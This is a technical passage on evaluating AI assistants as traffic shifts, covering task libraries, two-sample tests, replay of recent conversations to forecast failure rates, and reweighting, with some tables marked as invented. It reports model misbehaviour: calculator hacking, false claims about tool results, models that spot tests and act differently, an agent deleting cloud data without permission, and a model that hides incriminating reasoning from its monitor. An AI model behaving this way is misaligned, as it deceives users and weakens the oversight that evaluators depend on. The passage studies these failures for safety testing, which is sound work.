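| Task category (invented data) | Tasks in proportion to use | Tasks with a minimum of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 700 | 550 |
| Information | 600 | 500 |
| Coding | 400 | 350 |
| Health and personal advice | 200 | 300 |
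| Agentic tool use | 100 | 300 |

This allocation gives better information about the categories that could cause trouble if they grew, but makes estimates for today's mixture somewhat less precise. The library's plain average also no longer predicts the failure rate in deployment. With the failure rates from the running example, the system would fail 9.3% of the library's tasks on average, compared with 7.25% of tasks in deployment. The tester therefore has to weight each category by its share of use. Even with the extra tasks, the library would yield only about five safety failures on average, too few to measure safety failure rates well.

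Minimums should also cover categories that are rare now but likely to grow. Past traffic contains no tasks for the example's planned calendar tool, so the developer could reserve 100 of the 300 agentic places for calendar tasks, some taken from the trial and others written by experts.

Where possible, each task should have both a task score and a safety score. A tester who measures the two on separate tasks cannot tell when the system passes on safety only by refusing a harmless request. When refusal is the only acceptable response, the task score can record whether the refusal was clear and offered safe help.

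The grader, whether a program, a language model or a person, needs checking in every category. Even automated tests for code can be too lenient. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found in a blinded comparison that they would not have accepted many of them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests for lines of code that the existing tests missed. It also created wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests covered 251 of the 500 problems and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions, and all of the top 30 agents changed rank.

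If a grader is more lenient in one category than another, it creates a false difference between them or hides a real one. In the running example, if the grader missed half of the safety failures in health advice, the measured rate would be 0.25% instead of 0.50%. The predicted rise from moving ten percentage points of traffic from coding to health advice would then be 0.020 percentage points instead of 0.045. False alarms distort the measured rate most in categories where failures are rarest. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless writing responses, the measured safety failure rate for writing would be 0.22%, eleven times the true rate. People should therefore review every flagged response and a random sample of unflagged responses from each category.

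Before the test, the developer freezes the tasks, labels, grader instructions and software environment under one version number. OpenAI's researchers froze their grader prompts in this way to measure failures consistently before and after a release. If the grader changes, the tester should regrade old responses with the new one before comparing results.

### Holding out random tasks or whole families

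In a random hold-out, the developer sets aside a random share of the tasks in each category. The held-out tasks resemble the remaining ones, so the result shows how the system does on more tasks of the same kinds. The tester needs this for $r_k$ and to predict the effect of a mixture shift. The developer should randomise whole groups of related tasks, such as all conversations from one user or all variants of one template, so that near copies don't end up on both sides of the split.

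A family hold-out excludes a whole group, such as one language, one tool or one type of harm, from the developer's work on the system. It shows whether improvements carry over to tasks that nobody tuned for. For example, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes testing a classifier for unsafe prompts on risk topics that its developers had removed from training. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. A random split would have put copyright prompts in both training and testing, so this weakness would probably not have appeared.

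Yu and colleagues point out that information can still leak into this kind of test through pretraining and the choice of model. A general assistant has usually seen text on almost every topic, so the developer can usually claim only that it kept a task family out of later tuning.

A held-out family may also be harder than the tasks the system was trained on. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 90 on the domain where it was trained and 75 on a new one. If a model trained on the new domain would score only 70 there, the first model has transferred well despite its 15-point drop. In the paper's more than 14,000 comparisons, a move to a harder domain could explain many large drops. A developer can check for this by tuning a copy of the system on part of the family and testing both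 versions on the rest. If the tuned copy does no better, harder tasks probably explain the drop.

Random hold-outs and family hold-outs measure different things, so a library needs both. Kumar and colleagues, for example, report results on a random 20% of their data alongside results on three separate safety collections. A tester should not average the two kinds of result. A random hold-out estimates failure rates for known categories, while a family hold-out tests families the developer chose, which may not represent the new tasks users will bring.

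### Checking whether the library resembles deployment

Labels may match while the tasks themselves differ. The library's health questions could be shorter than real ones, or more polite. A classifier two-sample test looks for such differences without anyone having to name them in advance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of tasks from the library and from deployment, and label each with its origin.
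2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a testing part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict where a task came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the testing part.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the two sources are identical, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on the $n$ tasks in the testing part varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

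The running example's library deliberately has a larger share of agentic and health tasks than deployment does, and the classifier would detect this at once. The tester should therefore draw library tasks in deployment proportions, which allows a sample of about 1,500. If the tester adds 1,500 tasks from deployment and keeps half of the total for testing, a classifier that only guesses would exceed 52.1% accuracy just 5% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would exceed that threshold 99% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 52% would do so less than half the time.

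The score also says something about the size of the difference. For equal samples, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two full distributions of tasks. A true accuracy of 55% therefore means that the distributions differ by at least 10 percentage points. They may differ by more, because the classifier may not be the best possible one.

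A library can still be useful when the classifier's score is high, because the classifier may have picked up on dates, formatting or the placeholders that replace names in anonymised text, which may not affect failure rates. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples the classifier identified with most confidence. If these are mostly long conversations with several attached instructions, the library probably needs more of them. If they differ only in their placeholders, the tester can use the same placeholders in both samples and rerun the test.

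A score near 50% also doesn't prove that the library is adequate. If 0.5% of traffic is a new and dangerous kind of request missing from the library, and everything else matches, even the best possible classifier would reach only 50.25% accuracy. Running the test separately in each category makes such gaps easier to find, but each sample is smaller. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method is poorly suited to small datasets because some of the data must be used for training. With 300 agentic tasks from each source, the accuracy needed for significance at the 5% level rises to almost 55%.

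Besides detecting a shift, the classifier can help a tester reweight each task using the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that this ratio equals the classifier's odds that the task came from one source, multiplied by a known constant.

### Keeping the library up to date

A library loses value as people use it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that what a score reveals depends on the benchmark's age and exposure, and that useful information increasingly comes from items that are still difficult and unexposed. The developer should therefore log every use of each task and retire a task once it appears in public, enters training data, or someone uses it to fix a fault. A retired task can still be useful for development.

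New tasks should come from recent traffic and planned products, with the same labels and grader checks as the old ones. Some tasks should stay fixed, because if the developer replaced them all at once, a change in the failure rate could come from the system or from the tasks. In the example, 1,200 tasks might stay the same from one quarterly test to the next while the developer replaces some of the other 800. When the library changes, the tester should run at least one unchanged system on both the old and new versions. For the coding benchmark DeepSWE, *DeepSWE v1.1* similarly compares each model's pass rate under the old and new versions. It also reports a search of the projects behind the tasks for published solutions that an agent could copy, which found none.

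The core will become exposed over time, and comparing it with fresh tasks can reveal this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a related check, which looks for benchmark scores that rise after the benchmark's release by more than results on another benchmark would predict. Suppose the old system fails 10% of the core coding tasks and 11% of the new ones, while its successor fails 6% and 10.5%. The successor has improved by 4 points on the core but only 0.5 on fresh tasks, so the developer should suspect a leak. Without the old system's results on the new tasks, the gap might only mean that those tasks were harder. If the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the developer should retire the exposed part of the core and start a new one, running both for at least one test.

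The published result should include the log of these changes. Angulo and colleagues propose reporting each score with the kinds of task tested, the effort allowed for each attempt, the precautions against leaks, and whether the developer has regenerated the tasks, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. In their review of 41 evaluation documents, 13% gave the effort allowed and none addressed all five leak routes. These figures are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

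## Replaying recent conversations to forecast failure rates

The library in the running example yields too few safety failures to estimate their rate, but recent conversations can supply far more test cases. OpenAI uses them in a method it calls deployment simulation, which takes conversations people had with the current model, removes the last response from each and has the new model write a replacement. The share of replacements that are harmful or dishonest is the new model's forecast failure rate. If the developer in the running example replayed 200,000 conversations, they could expect about 264 safety failures, including 100 in health advice and 100 in agentic tool use.

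*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests the method on four ChatGPT models that reason in writing before they answer. The conversations run from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4.

### How a replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message.
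2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close to the live product as possible.
3. Audit the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for each type of failure and calculate the share of responses that show it.
5. After release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare the rates.

Because step 1 draws messages and not conversations, the result is a rate per response, and long conversations count for more.

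Each prefix gets only one new response, and the user cannot react to it, so a replay misses failures that develop over several turns. However, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in the researchers' preliminary experiments. The earlier responses in a prefix also come from the old model. If the new model had answered the first question more fully, the user might never have sent the follow-up used in the replay.

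A GPT-5 model grades each new response for 20 types of failure. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A developer could also grade the same responses for task failures.

Because these failure types are not task categories, a developer running a stability test would also label each prefix with its task category and calculate a failure rate for each category. OpenAI's published results do not include this breakdown, so they show the effect of changes in traffic as a whole.

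### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the pipeline and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses challenging prompts, real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the actual rate of some type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%).

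That comparison somewhat overstates the replay's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The comparison also counts only large changes, and no one knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, the replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16.

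A stability test also needs the failure rates themselves, because a pass limit applies to a rate. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
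| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay correctly predicted that the rate of false claims about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would persist would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

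Overall, the replay did no better than assuming that failure rates would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 failure types, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measured how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. Without one failure type, calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost equally. The replay was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. When a rate barely changes, the previous rate is already a good forecast, and a replay adds errors of its own.

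The replay's estimates were better than those from challenging prompts for 6 of 9 types of disallowed content. The researchers do not treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The estimates from challenging prompts were also easy to beat, since they came from fitting a separate line for each failure type through data from only three earlier models.

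OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so a method can score well by telling common failures from rare ones.

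The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has one success so far, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers showed afterwards that an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This was an easy case because calculator hacking was more common in GPT-5.1 than any other misalignment they tracked. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real traffic found nothing new. That makes a new failure with a rate above about 3 in 100,000 unlikely, provided the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

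### Separating shifted traffic from a faulty environment

A forecast can be wrong because the traffic changed or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions in which the model actually runs. The researchers separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Let $s_{\text{old}}$ be GPT-5.4's failure rate when replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, $s_{\text{new}}$ its rate when replayed on its own, and $a$ its actual rate in use. Then

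$$\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{a} = \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{a}$$

The left side is the forecast error. The first ratio on the right compares different prefixes with the same model and test environment, so it measures the effect of shifted traffic. The second compares different environments with the same model and traffic, so it measures the error from the test environment. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be correct by chance if the old prefixes double the estimated rate and the test environment halves it.

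Shifted traffic alone produced errors of at most about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference.

The traffic result is direct evidence about stability. The old prefixes came from December 2025 and January 2026 and the new ones from two weeks in March, so a quarterly test has to cover this kind of shift. With the model fixed, none of the 20 failure rates changed by more than about 2.5-fold. That is reassuring compared with the environment errors, but a rise of that size could still push a failure rate over a pass limit. In the running example, it would take the overall safety failure rate from 0.132% to 0.33%.

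The figure also comes from a single pair of periods, and it reflects more than a change in users' tasks, because different models generated the earlier responses in the two sets of prefixes. Chance also matters for the rarest failures, because a rate of 1.3 in 100,000 corresponds to fewer than three responses in a sample of 200,000.

Failure rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median failure type, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though the change of model mattered more for the types with the largest changes. Changes in traffic may not explain all of the weekly variation, because OpenAI also updated its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during these periods. Some of the variation is probably noise. GPT-5's conversations cover 14 weeks, at about 14,000 a week, so a failure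 with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would occur less than once a week on average.

The researchers sampled prefixes from throughout each deployment, but they now think the most recent traffic would give better forecasts. Older prefixes are still useful for testing stability. A developer can replay December's and March's prefixes with the same model to see how much the failure rate depends on the season.

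OpenAI now reduces environment errors by comparing one replay with another. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the pipeline "still experimental" because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic gave different rates from those in production. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi notes that some kinds of dishonesty rose and others fell, and that against the replayed GPT-5.4 the result "seems like a wash overall".

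In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared replays of the new model GPT-5.6 Sol and of GPT-5.5. The ratio between the two models' failure rates is still correct if the environment distorts both rates by the same factor, but it may not do so for every failure. For example, a faulty browser tool would most affect the measured rate of a model that tends to misuse the browser. The environment had become more accurate by then, with a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were still too large to be due to chance.

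These improvements had changed the pipeline so much since April that OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened.

Tests that do not use replay can also give different results from production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, describes a test in which a model plays a difficult user in long conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the updated Sol, but trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI had not yet explained the difference, but both results could be correct because the test concentrates on hard cases that are rare in ordinary use.

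### Old public conversations as a larger shift

WildChat allows a test under a larger shift because its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the prefixes are roughly two to three years older than the traffic they are used to predict. Its users got free access to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which are older and come from different users, with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of failure rates had a mean error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Both averages include errors from the environment, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of how much error the older traffic adds. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted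 which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outside testers usually cannot read a model's full written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the mean error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a wider analysis with two more models, o3 and GPT-5, and 19 failure types. Its figures are not directly comparable with the paper's. The mean error for misaligned behaviour was 3.6-fold with access to the reasoning and 4.0-fold without it. Replaying WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in actual use. Replaying conversations from long before a model existed can therefore reveal a failure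 that is new to that model.

Six of the eight types of misaligned behaviour, such as falsely reporting tool results or promising to work in the background, are closely connected to agentic work. For these, Sheahan and Carroll report "raw" errors about 37 times as large as for the other types. That number cannot be on the same scale as the 3.6-fold average for the same six types, so it is safer to conclude only that the forecasts were much worse. This is probably because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Even the production data in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than the coding agent Codex.

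Rankings of models were more reliable than rates. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This may be because common faults, such as overconfidence, dominate both scores. But a developer cannot tell from a correct ranking whether the best model's failure rate is below the pass limit.

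The researchers say their results are not evidence that forecasts are robust to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden expansions in the actions open to a model. They also name new applications, new third-party tools and world events as possible causes of a shift. In the running example, a replay could not measure the failure rate on the new calendar tool, so that rate would have to come from the library's calendar tasks.

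### When a system recognises a test

If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can hide a real instability or show a false one. Suppose the assistant in the running example fails on 0.50% of health requests in ordinary use, but only 0.05% when it recognises a test. If it recognises every health task in the library, health advice will look as safe as coding. The tester would predict no change in the overall safety failure rate when ten points of traffic move from coding to health advice, although the true rate would rise by a third. If the tester later replaced half of the health tasks with real conversations that the system did not recognise as tests, the measured failure rate on health tasks would jump from 0.05% to about 0.28%, though neither the system nor its users had changed.

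According to OpenAI, models' recognition that they are being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. This recognition can also increase between versions. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who tested OpenAI's o3 reports that some alignment training at least doubled the model's awareness of being evaluated. If a safety score improves after such training, part of the improvement could therefore come from better recognition of tests.

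*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares three signs that GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. For the first, a separate copy of the model read a whole conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. For the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. For the third, a monitor searched the reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee the model. The ranges cover different groups of tests.

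| Sign of recognition in GPT-5.2 | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The replayed conversations are close to real use on all three measures. The traditional tests differ greatly from real use, often because they contain obvious clues that they are tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

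The first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it reasons about being tested while working. In most capability tests, the model recognised nearly every task as a test but rarely reasoned about grading. The upper figure of 26.8% comes almost entirely from one group of tasks about sabotaging a safety evaluation, so it is weak evidence about alignment tests in general. The similar rates for replay and real use do not prove that the model cannot tell the two apart, because nobody asked it to compare them directly.

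Recognizing a test does not always make a system look safer. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, started with 371 artificial role-play scenarios. A language model wrote seven more natural versions of each, and they kept the one that a classifier trained on one model's internal activity rated most like real use. They then gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models. With the rewritten prompts, deceptive responses fell by 25 percentage points on average, while honest responses and refusals each rose by about 13 points. The fall in deception ranged from 3 points for the smallest model to 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the model used to train the classifier.

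This shows that wording can greatly change a measured safety failure rate, but the model recognizing the test may not be the main reason. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who wants to avoid blame and must answer a manager's question. In the rewrite, a user who has missed a deadline asks the model what to tell the manager. Playing a character who lies is a different task from advising a real person, so a difference in honesty is unsurprising. Also, only 26% of the rewritten prompts passed the classifier's threshold for real use, up from 15% of the originals. A cleaner experiment would keep the role-play and change only the clues that reveal the test.

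### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Testers often can't restore the exact state all these systems were in. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

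OpenAI instead has a second language model imitate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, choosing only tasks for which they had the complete code. To make the imitation realistic, the simulator could use four sources:

- the original run, so that identical tool calls could return identical results, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
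- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A third model then received a real ending and a simulated ending of the same task and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulation used none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it used all of them. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks also gave rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in actual use, which matters more for a forecast than how realistic the simulation looks.

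The realism score depends on the judge, so figures from different releases are hard to compare. For the GPT-5.6 system card, simulated runs won 42% of comparisons, but the judge was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulations may have become less realistic, or the judge may have been better at spotting them.

That replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored Sol's use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size. This supports using the method for agents, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI's employees, whose work differs from that of outside users.

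By September, OpenAI was using the method for a much more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from flags on ordinary tasks. The objection is fair, since a model that behaves well on routine coding could still behave badly in rare, higher-stakes situations, but it applies less to forecasts of failure rates in that same routine work.

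A greater problem for this forecast is that the flags depend on the model's written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. The fall in flags could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and grading real traffic with the same monitor after release would not reveal the error.

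## Recomputing results for a different mixture

A tester can estimate the overall failure rate for a new mixture by keeping the old results and changing only the weight on each one. Statisticians call this reweighting.

### Reweighting by category

Let $w'_k$ be the new share of category $k$, and let $\hat r_k$ be the failure rate the tester measured on $n_k$ tasks from that category. The estimate for the new mixture and its standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error, are

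$$\hat R(w') = \sum_k w'_k\,\hat r_k, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(w'_k)^2\,\hat r_k(1-\hat r_k)}{n_k}}$$

In the running example, suppose writing falls from 35% to 25% of traffic and agentic tool use rises from 5% to 15%. The new task failure rate is 7.25% + 0.10 × (25% − 4%) = 9.35%, and the new safety failure rate is 0.132% + 0.10 × (1.00% − 0.02%) = 0.230%.

The task failure rate therefore rises by about 29% and the safety failure rate by about 74%. The safety failure rate rises more because agentic tool use has 7.6 times the overall safety failure rate, but only 3.4 times the overall task failure rate. After the shift, agentic tool use would account for about two thirds of all safety failures, up from 38%. A rise of this size is plausible for real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replaying one model on conversations from two periods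 changed some failure rates by more, up to about 2.5-fold.

The overall rate changes in a straight line as traffic moves between two categories, so the tester can calculate the result for a shift of any size. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves this for a classifier used on two groups of people, where the slope of the line is the gap between the groups' rates. The paper treats a classifier as fair if the line is flat, since the overall rate then doesn't depend on how many people belong to each group. In the running example, each percentage point of traffic that moves from writing to agentic tool use adds 0.21 points to the task failure rate and about 0.01 points to the safety failure rate.

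### Reweighting by task

Changing the category weights does not account for changes within a category. Suppose drug doses make up 10% of health questions and have a safety failure rate of 4.1%, while all other health questions have a rate of 0.1%, which gives the category's overall rate of 0.50%. If drug doses grow to 30% of health questions, the category's rate rises to 1.30% and the safety failure rate across all categories rises from 0.132% to 0.212%.

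Importance weighting captures such changes by giving each task its own weight. Let $p_{\text{lib}}(t_i)$ be the probability of task $t_i$ in the library, $p'(t_i)$ its probability in the new mixture, and $y_i$ equal 1 if the system failed the task and 0 if it did not. Then

$$v_i = \frac{p'(t_i)}{p_{\text{lib}}(t_i)}, \qquad \hat R = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,y_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2\,(y_i-\hat R)^2}}{\sum_i v_i}$$

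If the library matches the old traffic, each drug-dose task counts three times as much as before, and every other health task counts 0.78 times as much. When all tasks in a category share one weight, the estimate is the same as with the category formula. The standard error is somewhat larger because this version also accounts for chance variation in the number of library tasks in each category, which fixed quotas prevent.

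A tester seldom knows these probabilities and has to estimate their ratio, for example with the classifier from the two-sample test. The estimated weights can be very noisy. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in estimating a model's average score on a benchmark by grading only a small part of it. One method favoured tasks on which a weaker model seemed unsure, then corrected for this by giving more weight to tasks that were less likely to be selected. On four benchmarks it did no better than choosing tasks at random. A task that was hard for the tested model could dominate the result if the weaker model was confident about it, because the task then received a very large weight.

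Liu and colleagues did better by sorting the tasks into five groups and weighting whole groups, which reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random choice. A few very large weights cause the same problem when traffic shifts, although their study didn't cover that case. A sensible default is therefore to weight by category and split a category when one part of it starts to grow, as with drug doses. Task-level weights can then serve as a check for changes the categories miss.

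### What reweighting assumes

Both methods assume that the library covers every kind of task in the new mixture and that the failure rate for each kind stays the same when its share changes. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same two assumptions when adapting benchmark scores to a deployment mixture. It also assumes that the tester knows the ratio of new to old shares and that this ratio has an upper limit.

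Even when a library covers a type of task, it may contain too few examples for reweighting to be reliable. If it contains three day-long agentic tasks, a tester can give them 5% of the total weight, but the result will then depend heavily on three outcomes. For the same reason, reweighting probably could not have improved the agentic forecasts that Sheahan and Carroll made from WildChat by much.

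The assumption of constant rates can fail because the users or tasks in a category often change as it grows. If a new product brings in many inexperienced users, or people start giving agents harder work, the failure rate on agentic tasks might rise from 25% to 30% as their share triples. The overall task failure rate would then be 10.10%, not 9.35%.

### Equal or proportional quotas

Reweighting loses precision when it puts more weight on categories with few library tasks. In a library of 2,000 tasks with quotas proportional to present traffic, only 100 tasks are agentic. After the ten-point shift, the estimated task failure rate has a standard error of about 0.82 percentage points, and those 100 tasks account for 63% of the variance. With equal quotas of 400 tasks per category, the standard error is

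$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2(0.0384) + 0.30^2(0.0564) + 0.20^2(0.0900) + 0.10^2(0.0736) + 0.15^2(0.1875)}{400}} \approx 0.0063$$

or about 0.63 points. Each number in brackets is $r_k(1-r_k)$ for one category. A proportional library would need about 3,300 tasks to be equally precise.

Testers often summarise the cost of reweighting as an effective sample size, which is the number of tasks drawn directly from the new mixture that would give the same precision:

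$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

If every outcome has the same variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i v_i^2 / (\sum_i v_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ tasks has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the formula. This derivation assumes that the size of the outcomes' deviations is unrelated to the weights, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the formula to work from the early 1990s, which included the caveat that there was "no guarantee" that the omitted part was small.

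In the running example, the formula leaves out enough to change which library looks best. The table also includes the library with a minimum of 300 tasks per category.

| Library of 2,000 tasks (invented data) | Agentic tasks | SE, present mixture | SE, shifted mixture | Effective sample size, shifted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional quotas | 100 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1,628 |
| Minimum of 300 | 300 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1,937 |
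| Equal quotas | 400 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1,778 |

The proportional library's variance is 67% higher than that of the library with equal quotas, because its largest weights fall on agentic tasks, whose outcomes vary most. Judged by effective sample size, it is only 8% worse. Effective sample size also ranks the library with a minimum of 300 first, although equal quotas give a slightly smaller standard error. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the outcome, as this measure does, can cause substantial error. It considers the measure useful when a tester wants one figure for many outcomes, but unreliable when the distribution of weights has a very long tail. The standard error is the better guide for any particular failure rate, though effective sample size can quickly warn a tester that a few tasks dominate.

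Equal quotas raise the standard error for present traffic only from 0.57 to 0.60 points. A tester who knew the new mixture in advance could estimate its results most precisely by making each quota proportional to $w'_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$. That would mean about 477 agentic tasks and a standard error of 0.61 points, which is hardly better than with equal quotas.

The standard error of the new safety failure rate, 0.230%, is 0.094 percentage points with equal quotas and about 0.16 points with proportional quotas. With proportional quotas, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 agentic tasks produces a safety failure, in which case the tester would estimate that moving traffic to agentic tool use adds no safety failures. Reweighting a replay of 200,000 conversations, about 10,000 of them agentic, would reduce the standard error to about 0.016 points.

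Grading is often the main expense, and Zhang and colleagues propose a way to do less of it. The tester obtains reliable grades for a random subset of tasks and cheap scores, for example from a language model, for all of them. If the cheap scores show that the subset is harder than the whole library, the tester lowers the estimated failure rate accordingly. The method tolerates bias in the cheap scores because it uses only the difference between their averages in the subset and in the library. Across eight benchmarks, it reduced the mean squared error about 5.5-fold compared with using the reliable grades alone. Those tests measured accuracy at different levels of difficulty or length. Zhang and colleagues derive a version for deployment mixtures but do not test it.

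### What happens to benchmark scores under new weights

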